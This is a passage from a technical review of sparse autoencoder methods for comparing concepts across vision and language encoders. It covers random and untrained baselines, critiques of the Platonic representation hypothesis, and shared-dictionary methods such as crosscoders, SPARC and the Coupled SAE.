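In an earlier run, which Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2 had a pass rate of 41%. Halving the dictionary was associated with a much higher pass rate, as in language models. At layer 6, each SAE used an average of 552 features per patch, far more than in the other settings, which may partly explain that layer's low pass rate.

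A feature might fail because the second SAE splits it among several features. Li tested this by building each replacement as a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. The number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 of 2,560 at layer 6 of DINOv2. Among pairs with weakly similar directions, at most 11 replacements passed in any setting. So splitting explains few of the failures between seeds, although it could be common between different encoders.

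The same work gives an idea of how high a correlation must be before two features are interchangeable. At the layer where both features act, the error between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, *ρ* the cosine between the features' values across patches, and *r* the ratio of the sizes of those values. The best possible ratio is *r* = *cρ*, which leaves an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires *cρ* to be at least 0.87. Even features with identical directions would need almost the same pattern of activity. The cosine *ρ* resembles a Pearson correlation without the subtraction of the means, so typical cross-modal correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 are far from this standard. They indicate related features, not features that would do the same job.

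No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. This result was almost inevitable, because DINOv2's base version has 768 numbers per patch, and in that many dimensions the closest of 6,144 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.13. The control shows that the test is strict, but it is weak evidence that the trained features are meaningful.

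### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge SAEs by whether people or language models can describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs need a trained network to produce describable features. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations.

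A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Randomised networks scored lower in the smaller models, so the test has some value, but a high score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the network learned.

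Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This control scored close to chance. A randomised network with consistent token vectors still preserves information about which token it received, so an SAE can recover features for individual tokens.

In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features in the randomised models remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A score that measures only how well a description fits can miss this difference, because a trivial feature, such as one active on the word *snow*, is easy to describe accurately.

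Training the SAE itself may also contribute less than its scores suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs on language models with versions whose directions were frozen at random values or could move only a little from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72.

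In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, so they could check directly whether an SAE had found the right ones. When some directions were common and others rare, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%.

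TopK is less reproducible in language models, but it recovers more of the ground truth in this artificial setting. The result partly supports the survey's choice of TopK. It also suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from the survey's dictionaries, which makes the Brazilian flag a more doubtful case than the zebra.

### The control that encoder comparisons lack

A similarity score can be compared with at least three kinds of baseline, and each removes something different.

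| Control | What stays | What it removes | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Trained encoders and SAEs | The link between an image and its caption | Cornet and colleagues |
| Random SAE | Trained models and matching inputs | The learned feature directions | Wang and colleagues, for two language models |
| Untrained encoder | Matching inputs and newly trained SAEs | Everything the encoder learned | No one in the survey of 21 encoders |

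Shuffling the pairs rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement that comes directly from the inputs. Suppose an untrained image encoder has a feature for mostly white pictures, and an untrained text encoder has one for the word "snow". They would correlate on COCO although neither network had learned anything about snow. Shuffling would remove the correlation, so the original match would look like evidence of a shared concept.

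An untrained control would be most useful for comparisons between image encoders. These encoders receive the same pixels, and their average score on COCO is much higher across all layers than at the last layer alone. Simple colour and texture features in the early layers might account for much of that difference. If untrained image encoders also scored highly across all layers, the large gap between same-modality and cross-modal scores would be weak evidence about shared concepts. This control would require training new SAEs, but not new encoders.

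### The claim that models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from images, text or something else. This Platonic representation hypothesis concerns whole representations rather than individual features, but if it is right, larger encoders should share more concepts.

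Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They used the nearest-neighbour measure that Herbst and colleagues later applied to individual layers. The score is the average share of neighbours that an image and its caption have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_i^{\text{image}} \cap N_i^{\text{text}}|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *k* = 10 is the number of neighbours. More capable language models scored higher against DINOv2.

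*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size can inflate such scores in two ways. First, some measures compare the overall pattern of variation in two sets of vectors, and with few samples these can make unrelated wide representations look alike. For one common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by chance grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of samples. For neighbour overlap, the score expected by chance is only *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours compared, and it does not depend on width.

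Depth causes the second problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. With *M* layer pairs, chance variation of size σ around an average μ gives an expected maximum of at most

$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant *C*. Deeper models supply more layer pairs, so they can get higher scores without any better agreement.

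Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Let *τ* be the cut-off that a score must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. The calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if *τ* is 0.30, but 0.37 if *τ* is only 0.05. Perfect agreement stays at 1.

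They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original kind of data. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Some trend in CKA may remain, since its correlation is still 0.45.

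### Near neighbours among millions

How close a nearest neighbour can be depends on the available examples. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the best match for a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the same queries but enlarged the pool to a million pairs and then to 15 million.

With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small set to 0.008 in the largest, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so the drop isn't only due to the task getting harder. When *k*, the number of neighbours, was kept at 1% of the set size, the cross-modal score remained stable.

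Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1% of the pool, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration is still fairly coarse. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute similarly in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice and argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the top, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, near the bottom.

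Koepke and colleagues also tested the trend with 55 language models. Newer models didn't continue it when ability was measured by four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' alignment worse than their average did. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by text prediction and common sense, so the result depends on how ability is measured.

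They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. One ImageNet result supports this well. The rank correlation between the two models' pairwise distances was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Other results support it less. Agreement between class averages was 0.79, or 84% of the lowest value for a pair of vision models, but agreement within classes was similar, at 77–85% of the vision models' level. By this measure, the cross-modal gap is about as large for broad categories as for differences within them.

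### What carries over to correlation scores

MPPC and wMPPC also take the maximum over many candidates, so the warning about depth applies to them. Using the chance levels calculated earlier as the cut-off, the calibration formula would lower the average image-to-text score for large models from 0.204 to 0.194 on COCO and from 0.180 to 0.137 on Flowers. Calibration is therefore useful mainly for comparing datasets.

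It also does not change the survey's result on size. Across all layers, a large encoder has more than twice as many features as a base one. If the extra candidates inflate the scores, they should favour the large encoders. The base encoders still score slightly higher, so removing that advantage would widen the difference.

The lesson about coarse agreement is more serious, because more data doesn't automatically make a correlation a finer test. Suppose giraffes appear in 2% of images, and an image feature and a text feature are both zero everywhere else. On the giraffe images, each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, but the two vary independently. Their correlation over the whole dataset is

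$$r = \frac{0.02 - 0.02^2}{0.02 \times 1.09 - 0.02^2} \approx 0.92$$

Within the giraffe images, the correlation is zero. The features are correlated only through the presence of a giraffe, not through details such as its size or pose. Adding millions of similar image-caption pairs would not change the overall correlation of 0.92. A better test would use COCO's object labels to correlate the features within each category.

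Whole-representation scores also depend on how the vectors are spread out. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used neighbour overlap to predict how well 70 vision encoders would work with three language models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.194. It rose to 0.782 when they first whitened the vectors, which means rescaling them so that a few high-variance directions no longer dominate.

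Pearson correlation puts features on an equal scale, but only after the SAE has learned them. The SAE's squared reconstruction loss gives more weight to high-variance directions, so those directions may determine which features it learns. Training SAEs on whitened activations would show whether this affects wMPPC.

### An alternative to sparse autoencoders

Repeating a result with a different extraction method can check whether it depends on how SAEs learn. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2026), who also worked on the survey, propose one such method in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*. It looks for concepts in the differences between activation vectors, and is named after the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who understood concepts as differences.

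The method subtracts activation vectors from each other and clusters similar differences. If many differences between pictures point in nearly the same direction, that direction is a candidate concept. The formal justification comes from discriminant analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding directions along which groups differ. The clustering also accounts for how skewed the activations are, to produce a more varied set of concepts. A skewed distribution has a long tail on one side, as expected for something absent from most inputs and strongly present in a few.

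Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne tested the method on five image, language and audio models. Its concepts scored higher for quality than those from several SAE variants, and nearly as high as those from supervised methods. Changing activations along the extracted concept directions also altered the models' behaviour.

A method can produce better individual concepts without changing the average overlap between two encoders, so these results don't show that the survey's dictionaries are wrong. But the same correlations could be computed with the new directions instead of SAE features. The seven types of feature that Cornet and colleagues associate with captions would be good to test this way, particularly if the vision-only encoders lacked a match under both methods.

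## Training one dictionary for several models

Scores such as wMPPC compare separately trained dictionaries, so some of the mismatches come from the SAEs rather than the encoders. Researchers can instead train the SAEs together on the same inputs, so that feature 500 means the same thing in every model. They can then look up how strongly each encoder activates feature 500 on a given photograph, without first having to match features between dictionaries.

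Each model still needs its own encoding map (from its vectors to the code) and its own decoding map (from the code back to its vectors), because the models' vectors differ in length and coordinates. The models share only the numbering of the features.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers of a language model, or a model with its fine-tuned version. A crosscoder adds up the feature values from all the models and applies a sparsity rule σ, such as TopK, to the sum:

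$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_{\text{enc}}^m x_m\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = W_{\text{dec}}^m z + b_m, \qquad L = \sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Each input has only one code, which the models share by definition. The sparsity rule also discourages duplicate features. If one feature represented giraffes for DINOv2 and another represented them for SigLIP, every giraffe photograph would use two of the *k* available places instead of one.

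The drawback is that training makes only the code summed across models interpretable, not each model's contribution to it, as Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. Suppose DINOv2's encoding map adds 5 to the giraffe feature and SigLIP's adds nothing. The sum is 5, and both decoding maps can use it. Without DINOv2, the feature disappears from the code, even if SigLIP represents giraffes well.

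### Universal SAEs

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ICML 2025 paper on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, avoids the sum. Each training step picks one model *i* at random, computes a code from that model's vector alone and decodes it into the vectors of every model:

$$z_i = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^i (x_i - b_i)\right), \qquad L = \sum_j \lVert x_j - (W_{\text{dec}}^j z_i + b_j) \rVert^2$$

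The term with *j* = *i* is ordinary reconstruction. The other terms train translation, in which the code from one model is used to reconstruct the activations of another. Each encoding map therefore learns to produce a usable code without the other models' activations, but the loss does not directly compare the codes that two models produce for the same photograph.

### SPARC: choosing features jointly

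*SPARC*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, adds such a link. Each model first gives every feature a value, $h^m$. SPARC sums these values over the models, finds the *k* features with the highest totals and makes those features active in all the models:

$$I = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_m h^m\Big), \qquad z^m_k = \begin{cases}\max(h^m_k, 0) & \text{if } k \in I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

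This is Global TopK. Unlike a crosscoder, SPARC keeps a separate code for each model, with its own values for the chosen features. The loss adds ordinary reconstruction and translation between every pair of models:

$$L = \sum_m \ell\left(x_m, D_m(z^m)\right) + \lambda \sum_{m \ne n} \ell\left(x_n, D_n(z^m)\right)$$

where $D_m$ is model *m*'s decoding map and ℓ is a normalised squared error.

An invented example with *k* = 2 shows what changes when the models choose together:

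| Feature | Image encoder | Text encoder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With Local TopK, which selects the highest-valued features separately for each model, the image encoder activates features 1 and 2 and the text encoder activates features 1 and 3. With Global TopK, both activate features 1 and 2. The text encoder now activates feature 2 despite its low value there, and no longer activates feature 3, which has its second-highest value.

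*SPARC* compares these options on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, using DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of a CLIP model. The dictionary has 8,192 features and *k* is 64. To measure how well two models agree on a feature, *SPARC* takes the 50 test images that activate it most strongly in each model and counts their labels. It then computes a generalised Jaccard similarity, which is the sum of the smaller counts for each label divided by the sum of the larger counts. If one model's images have 40 giraffe labels and 10 zebra labels, and the other's have 30 giraffe, 10 zebra and 10 tree labels, the similarity is 40 / 60, or 0.67.

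| Method | Trained to translate | Mean Jaccard | Features alive in all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK | yes | 0.80 | 84.4% |
| Global TopK | no | 0.73 | 98.2% |
| Local TopK | yes | 0.26 | 43.6% |
| Local TopK | no | 0.17 | 85.7% |
| Universal SAE | yes | 0.22 | 45.3% |

Most of the increase in similarity comes from choosing features jointly, which raises it from 0.17 to 0.73 even without training codes to reconstruct other models' activations. Adding this translation step raises it by only 0.07, to 0.80. That average covers all 8,192 features, including the 15.6% that are dead in every encoder. The live features average about 0.95 if dead features count as zero, or about 0.77 if they count as perfect matches.

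Selecting features jointly also makes a high Jaccard score easier to achieve. A feature can be active in the text encoder only on inputs where its combined total across the encoders is high enough for it to be selected. If the two image encoders supply most of that total, the text encoder's top 50 will show the same objects as theirs, even if the text encoder responds weakly.

A higher Jaccard score does not always mean better retrieval. The retrieval test matches a photograph's code from one encoder to the most similar code from another, and the match is correct only if the second code comes from the same photograph or its caption. From DINOv2 to CLIP's image encoder, Local TopK is correct 30.2% of the time and Global TopK 28.4%, although their Jaccard scores are 0.26 and 0.80. Global TopK does better than Local TopK from images to captions, but its 3.4% is still well below the 9.8% that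 CLIP's original vectors achieve.

With Global TopK, codes from one encoder explain 41–56% of the variance in another's activations. These figures also need caution, because under Global TopK's formula, DINOv2 helps choose which features are active in the caption's code. When that code is used to rebuild DINOv2's vector, some of the information may have come from DINOv2 itself. With Local TopK, DINOv2's codes explain 30% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors, but translation in the other direction has an error several times that of predicting the mean.

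The Universal SAE baseline looks weak in this comparison, explaining only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's own activations. In a larger test with ten encoders, it explains 79% of the variance in the text encoder E5, whether the code comes from E5 or from a photograph passed through DINOv2. This is hard to understand, because a reconstruction that ignored its input would score about zero under the stated formula. Other researchers got much better results from Universal SAEs, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.22 probably overstates the difference between the methods.

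Sharing also has drawbacks. In *SPARC*'s ablations, Global TopK raised each model's own reconstruction error by 0.03–0.06 compared with Local TopK, while it lowered translation error by 0.04–0.16. Single features also predicted image labels less well in the full version. For the text encoder, the best single-feature classifier had a loss of 0.565, compared with 0.490 for Local TopK without translation and 0.693 for guessing.

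A more practical test uses a caption to locate objects through DINOv2, which was trained without text. *SPARC* multiplies DINOv2's code by the text encoder's code and traces the result back to the parts of the photograph that contribute most. On COCO, which was not used to train the dictionary, the highlighted regions scored 0.143 for overlap with the correct objects, compared with 0.157 for CLIP's own image and text vectors. The method fails on details, however, and highlighted nearly the same region for a cat's ears, eyes and nose. CLIP's own similarity varied more with the wording.

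### Why translation does not guarantee consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues argue that these methods pursue different goals under the name of alignment. They distinguish translation from concept consistency, and agreement on each input from agreement in distribution:

| | For each input | In distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Model A's code, decoded for model B, rebuilds B's vector for the same input | The vectors rebuilt from A have the same distribution as B's real vectors |
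| Concept consistency | A and B have the same code for the same input | The codes of A and B have the same distribution |

If both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, consistency on each input implies translation. Write $E_A$ and $D_A$ for model A's encoding and decoding maps, and likewise for B. Then

$$D_B(E_A(x_A)) = D_B(E_B(x_B)) = x_B$$

The first equality holds because the codes agree, and the second because B's SAE reconstructs its own input.

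Translation between A and B doesn't imply that their codes are the same. It means that both codes decode to $x_B$, but different codes can decode to the same vector when a dictionary has more directions than the vector has dimensions, as SAE dictionaries nearly always do.

Suppose A's SAE has learned giraffes as feature 7 and B's has learned them as feature 12. Training for translation can copy the giraffe direction into position 7 of B's decoding map and position 12 of A's. Either code can then reconstruct a giraffe in either model, so the translation loss is low. But every giraffe photograph still activates feature 7 in A's SAE and feature 12 in B's. Dhimoila and colleagues note that training can get stuck with this duplication, because moving either feature would temporarily make reconstruction worse. The crosscoder's limit on the summed code would discourage the duplication, but a Universal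 SAE has no such limit.

An experiment on artificial data with known concepts confirmed the problem. Training for translation gave a translation score of 0.99 but a consistency score of 0.00. Training for consistency gave 0.98 for translation and 0.99 for consistency.

Agreement in distribution is weaker still, because it doesn't require a feature to be active on the same photographs in both models. Feature 7 might have the same distribution of values in A and B, and be active on 2% of photographs in each, but be active on giraffes in A and trains in B.

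Dhimoila and colleagues also tested cycle consistency, which requires that translating a vector from A to B and back recovers the original. Some earlier work on translation between languages used it to avoid needing paired data. In their tests, it did not indicate alignment. SAEs with no link between them explained 56% of the variance after a round trip, while SAEs trained for translation explained only 12%.

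### The InterVenchA benchmark

Dhimoila and colleagues built InterVenchA to measure the two properties separately. It adapts an existing benchmark for language-model SAEs and tests whether something learned from one model's features still works when applied to another model.

One test trains an ImageNet classifier limited to a few features of model A's code. Each of these features gets a weight, such as a large positive weight on feature 7 for the class "giraffe". The consistency version applies the same weights to the same-numbered features of B's code. The translation version uses the weights to combine directions from B's dictionary, then applies the result to B's original vectors instead of B's code.

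Other tests remove features. One test takes the features that matter in A for recognising attributes of faces, sets them to zero in B, and checks whether B loses that ability but can still classify ImageNet photographs. Another removes the features for ten ImageNet classes and checks whether the remaining classes are unaffected. The translation score also includes the variance that translated vectors explain and how well they work in place of the originals. A separate extraction score covers the same abilities within a single model.

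The vision experiments used base-sized versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT on ImageNet, with dictionaries eight times as wide as the vectors. These are the results:

| Method | Extraction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 |
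| All three, with every image paired | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal SAE | 0.895 | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.887 | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoding map alone | 0.860 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Coupled SAE, 1 image in 1,000 paired | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

With real encoders, neither property ensures the other. The low translation score after training for consistency is compatible with the proof, which assumes perfect reconstruction and exact agreement, because extraction fell to 0.576 here. The consistency loss is the squared difference between two codes, so training can reduce it by making both codes carry less information, and in the extreme case two codes that are always zero agree perfectly.

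### What a consistency score of zero means

SAEs trained only for reconstruction score 0.000 on consistency. The benchmark transfers classifier weights by feature number, but the order of features in a separately trained SAE is arbitrary. If feature 7 represents giraffes in one SAE and bridges in the other, the giraffe classifier fails, even if the second SAE has a good giraffe feature at number 4,051. The score therefore doesn't mean that DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT have no concepts in common.

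Randomly renumbering the features of a single SAE would stop classifier weights from transferring between the original and the renumbered version, even though the two dictionaries would have identical content. Dhimoila and colleagues correct for feature order in their artificial data, where they compare an SAE with the true concepts, but their benchmark for real encoders doesn't include this step. The benchmark also sets the feature-removal scores to zero when a transferred classifier is less than about 10% accurate, so it can miss weak agreement.

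The 0.000 result is therefore compatible with the substantial correlations that Cornet and colleagues found between separately trained SAEs. A fairer baseline would be to match the features one to one using paired data and renumber them before running the benchmark again. The remaining gap would measure what joint training adds beyond a common numbering.

Crosscoder training gives all models a common feature numbering, so the crosscoder's fall from 0.794 to 0.000 needs another explanation. Its encoding maps probably learned to work only as a sum. Each map may supply only part of a feature's activation, and applying a sparsity rule to that part alone can select quite different features. A crosscoder can therefore show agreement between models even when its encoding maps don't agree at all on their own.

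### The Coupled SAE

The Coupled SAE, also from Dhimoila and colleagues, trains for reconstruction, translation and consistency together. For the last two it adds losses on distributions, which don't require the researcher to know which inputs belong together. For consistency, this loss compares the spread of each feature's values in a batch of *n* inputs. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_k \int \left|\varphi_k^A(t) - \varphi_k^B(t)\right|^2 w(t)\,dt, \qquad \varphi_k^A(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} e^{\,i t z_k^A(x)}$$

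where $z_k^A(x)$ is the value of feature *k* in model A, *i* is the imaginary unit and *w* is a weighting function. The function φ, called the characteristic function, determines a distribution completely, so the loss is zero only if the feature's values have the same distribution in both models.

On real encoders, the distribution losses alone scored only 0.012 for translation and 0.000 for consistency, probably because there are too many ways to make distributions match, as in the example of giraffes and trains. Adding the losses on individual inputs for about 1,200 of the 1.2 million images raised the scores to 0.738 and 0.795. A few known pairs therefore seem to be enough to determine which features correspond.

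The Coupled SAE's advantage is that it does well on both consistency and translation, though it isn't clearly better than the best earlier method on either. The crosscoder's summed code scores 0.794 on consistency, and the Universal SAE scores 0.731 on translation. The Coupled SAE's translation score is 0.738 in one table and 0.732 in another table of the same paper, and the lower score is practically tied with the Universal SAE's.

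When Dhimoila and colleagues kept all the useful losses and reduced the number of pairs, performance barely changed. The version with every image paired scored only 0.619 on consistency, but it lacked the distribution losses, so its low score is not evidence that fewer pairs are better.

The 1-in-1,000 result also comes from favourable conditions. The unpaired data was made by shuffling the images separately for each model, so every model still received the same set of photographs. Truly unpaired collections, such as news photographs and encyclopaedia text, would contain different concepts in different proportions. Assuming that a feature has the same distribution in both models could then lead to false matches.

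Dhimoila and colleagues also found that combining losses helped when they compared images with captions inside CLIP-type VLMs. Training for translation and consistency on all pairs gave scores of 0.277 and 0.345, while training with 1 pair in 1,000 and distribution losses gave 0.505 and 0.554. These scores are lower than those for image encoders, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because the tests here use CLIP's matching loss and classification from class names. The separate Aligned SAE can use the same maps for images and text only because CLIP already places both in one space.

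A final experiment used two encoders that had never been trained together, the image encoder DINOv2 and a text encoder based on RoBERTa. After training on web images and captions, the Coupled SAE translated DINOv2's summary vector for each ImageNet photograph into the text encoder's space, and the nearest class name was taken as the prediction. Its accuracy matched what Maniparambil and colleagues had reported for a small neural network trained to connect two such encoders.

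This is good evidence that a sparse code can carry information about object categories from an image encoder to an unrelated text encoder. However, it tests only translation, so the photograph and the class name could activate different features and still end up close together in the text encoder's space. The Coupled SAE also learned the connection from captioned images, so the result doesn't show that the two encoders organized their concepts similarly before this training.

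### Can a shared dictionary show that concepts were already shared?

The same objection applies to any dictionary trained to make models agree, because the agreement may reflect the training instead of the models. SPARC's Jaccard score is one example, since SPARC selects the active features jointly across models. Even if someone gave its text encoder captions from unrelated photographs, the score could stay well above zero.

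Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, removed this effect by testing each model alone. They used four language models of about a billion parameters each. Their method resembles SPARC but differs in two ways. It scales each model's values before summing them, so that a model with large activations can't dominate the choice of features. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model also selects the features for all the models, which prepares each model to be used alone.

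SPARC's feature values were more strongly correlated across models than SharedSAE's when features were selected jointly, but less strongly when they were selected separately for each model. SPARC's reconstruction was also worse with separate selection. Its average explained variance fell from 0.732 to 0.613, and its explained variance for Gemma 3 fell from 0.631 to 0.251. SharedSAE's explained variance hardly changed, going from 0.799 with joint selection to 0.803 with separate selection.

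Ognev and colleagues also matched the features of separately trained SAEs by their correlation, to estimate how well features can be matched after training. SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high. This could be because separate training hides real overlap by splitting concepts differently each time, or because joint training creates features that neither model would have had otherwise. One could test which explanation is right by looking for each shared feature in several SAEs trained on one model alone. The study covers only text, so its numbers don't measure how far images and text agree.

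Translation between encoders can also be tested on photographs that weren't used in training. If two encoders had nothing in common, training could still fit chance relationships in the training data, but translation would fail on new photographs. Success therefore shows that one encoder's activations predict the other's. An ordinary linear map could show this too, and successful translation doesn't show that the encoders divide the information into the same features.

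SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that dedicated SAEs explain, and the Coupled SAE's extraction score is only 0.02 below that of separate SAEs. These small losses also suggest that the models are related, since forcing unrelated models into one sparse code should make reconstruction much worse. A large dictionary could keep the losses small by reserving different features for different models, but the Coupled SAE's high consistency score makes that explanation unlikely in its case.

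A comparison should also be able to find concepts that are *not* shared. SPARC almost completely prevents this, because in its full version no feature is alive in some encoders and dead in others. With the Universal SAE baseline, 17.7% of features were alive in only one of the three encoders and 33.6% in two. *SPARC* treats such features as failures of alignment. Some probably are, but others could be what a researcher hopes to find, such as a visual texture that is never described in captions. Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't explicitly model such features either.

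Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give them a place of their own. They project the vectors of all the models to the same length with fixed random matrices, then use one encoding map for every model. A learned gate $g_k$ between 0 and 1 sends each feature mostly to a shared decoding map or mostly to private ones:

$$\hat{x}_m = D^{\text{shared}}(g \odot z_m) + D_m^{\text{private}}\left((1-g) \odot z_m\right)$$

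where ⊙ multiplies the values feature by feature. The directions themselves are now common to the models, whereas a Universal SAE or SPARC has a separate direction for each feature in each model. The loss rewards reconstruction from both parts together and from the shared part alone. It also rewards codes that agree across models and gates close to 0 or 1.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared and private parts together explained 60% of the variance. The shared part alone explained 54% and the private part alone 11%. These figures are an unreliable measure of how much the encoders share, because the loss trains the shared part to reconstruct as much as possible by itself and has no similar term for the private part. The unexplained 40% could also contain much of what is specific to each model. With a single gate, a concept that only two of the three encoders share fits neither the shared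 nor the private category.

Zhu and Luo also applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, which was not used in training, and report a reconstruction about 50% better than predicting the average vector. This answers part of the objection, since CLIP can't have influenced the dictionary. But a large dictionary might reconstruct unfamiliar vectors fairly well whatever its features mean. In language models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random directions did nearly as well as trained ones on several tests. Reconstructing CLIP's vectors with a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the 50% depends on concepts learned from the other three encoders.

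## Image and text features inside one joint embedding space

Unlike separately trained encoders, a VLM such as CLIP has a single space in which image and text vectors are directly comparable. One SAE can therefore encode both, with no need to match features between dictionaries. With an ordinary SAE, however, a photograph of a giraffe and the word "giraffe" usually activate different features, even though CLIP's training pulls each image towards its caption.

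### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues described the modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors in a joint space, in 2022. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in six VLMs. On Laion, the average image vector and the average text vector were 0.72 apart for the base version of CLIP and 1.08 apart for SigLIP2. The largest possible distance is 2, since all the vectors have length 1. Despite the gap, CLIP matched an image or caption to its correct partner among 256 candidates 97% of the time.

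The form of the contrastive loss allows both facts to be true. Suppose the gap changes the similarity of every image with every caption by the same amount *a*. The change cancels out:

$$-\log \frac{e^{c(s_{ii}+a)}}{\sum_j e^{c(s_{ij}+a)}} = -\log \frac{e^{c\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c\,s_{ij}}}$$

Training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so a uniform gap does not increase the training loss. This explains why the gap can persist, but not why it forms. Researchers have suggested that each encoder tends to place its outputs in a narrow cone from the start, and that contrastive training and wrongly paired examples then keep the cones apart.

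### Features that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the joint spaces of four VLMs: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Each SAE had 4,096 features and used BatchTopK, which keeps the highest values across a whole batch, so *k* is an average rather than a fixed number per input. For each feature *i* they computed a modality score from its average activation on images and on texts:

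$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

A feature scores 1 if only images activate it and 0 if only texts do. In all four models, these were the two most common scores. The pattern became much stronger when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average activation, so the features that contribute most to reconstruction are almost all unimodal.

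The most active features were also the most reproducible across training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs from five random seeds and paired the features of different runs one to one. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active features of each run, which accounted for 99% of the total activation. The most active features also stayed roughly the same when the researchers changed the proportion of images and texts in the training data, although more text produced more text-specific features.

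This supports claims about common features, but the other 3,584 features, which together account for the remaining 1% of the activation, change substantially between runs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many unimodal features do not point in a direction specific to their modality. They projected image and text vectors onto a feature's direction and tried to tell images from text using the result. For many features, this worked little better than guessing. Their explanation is that the sparsity rule turns a small difference between modalities into a large one.

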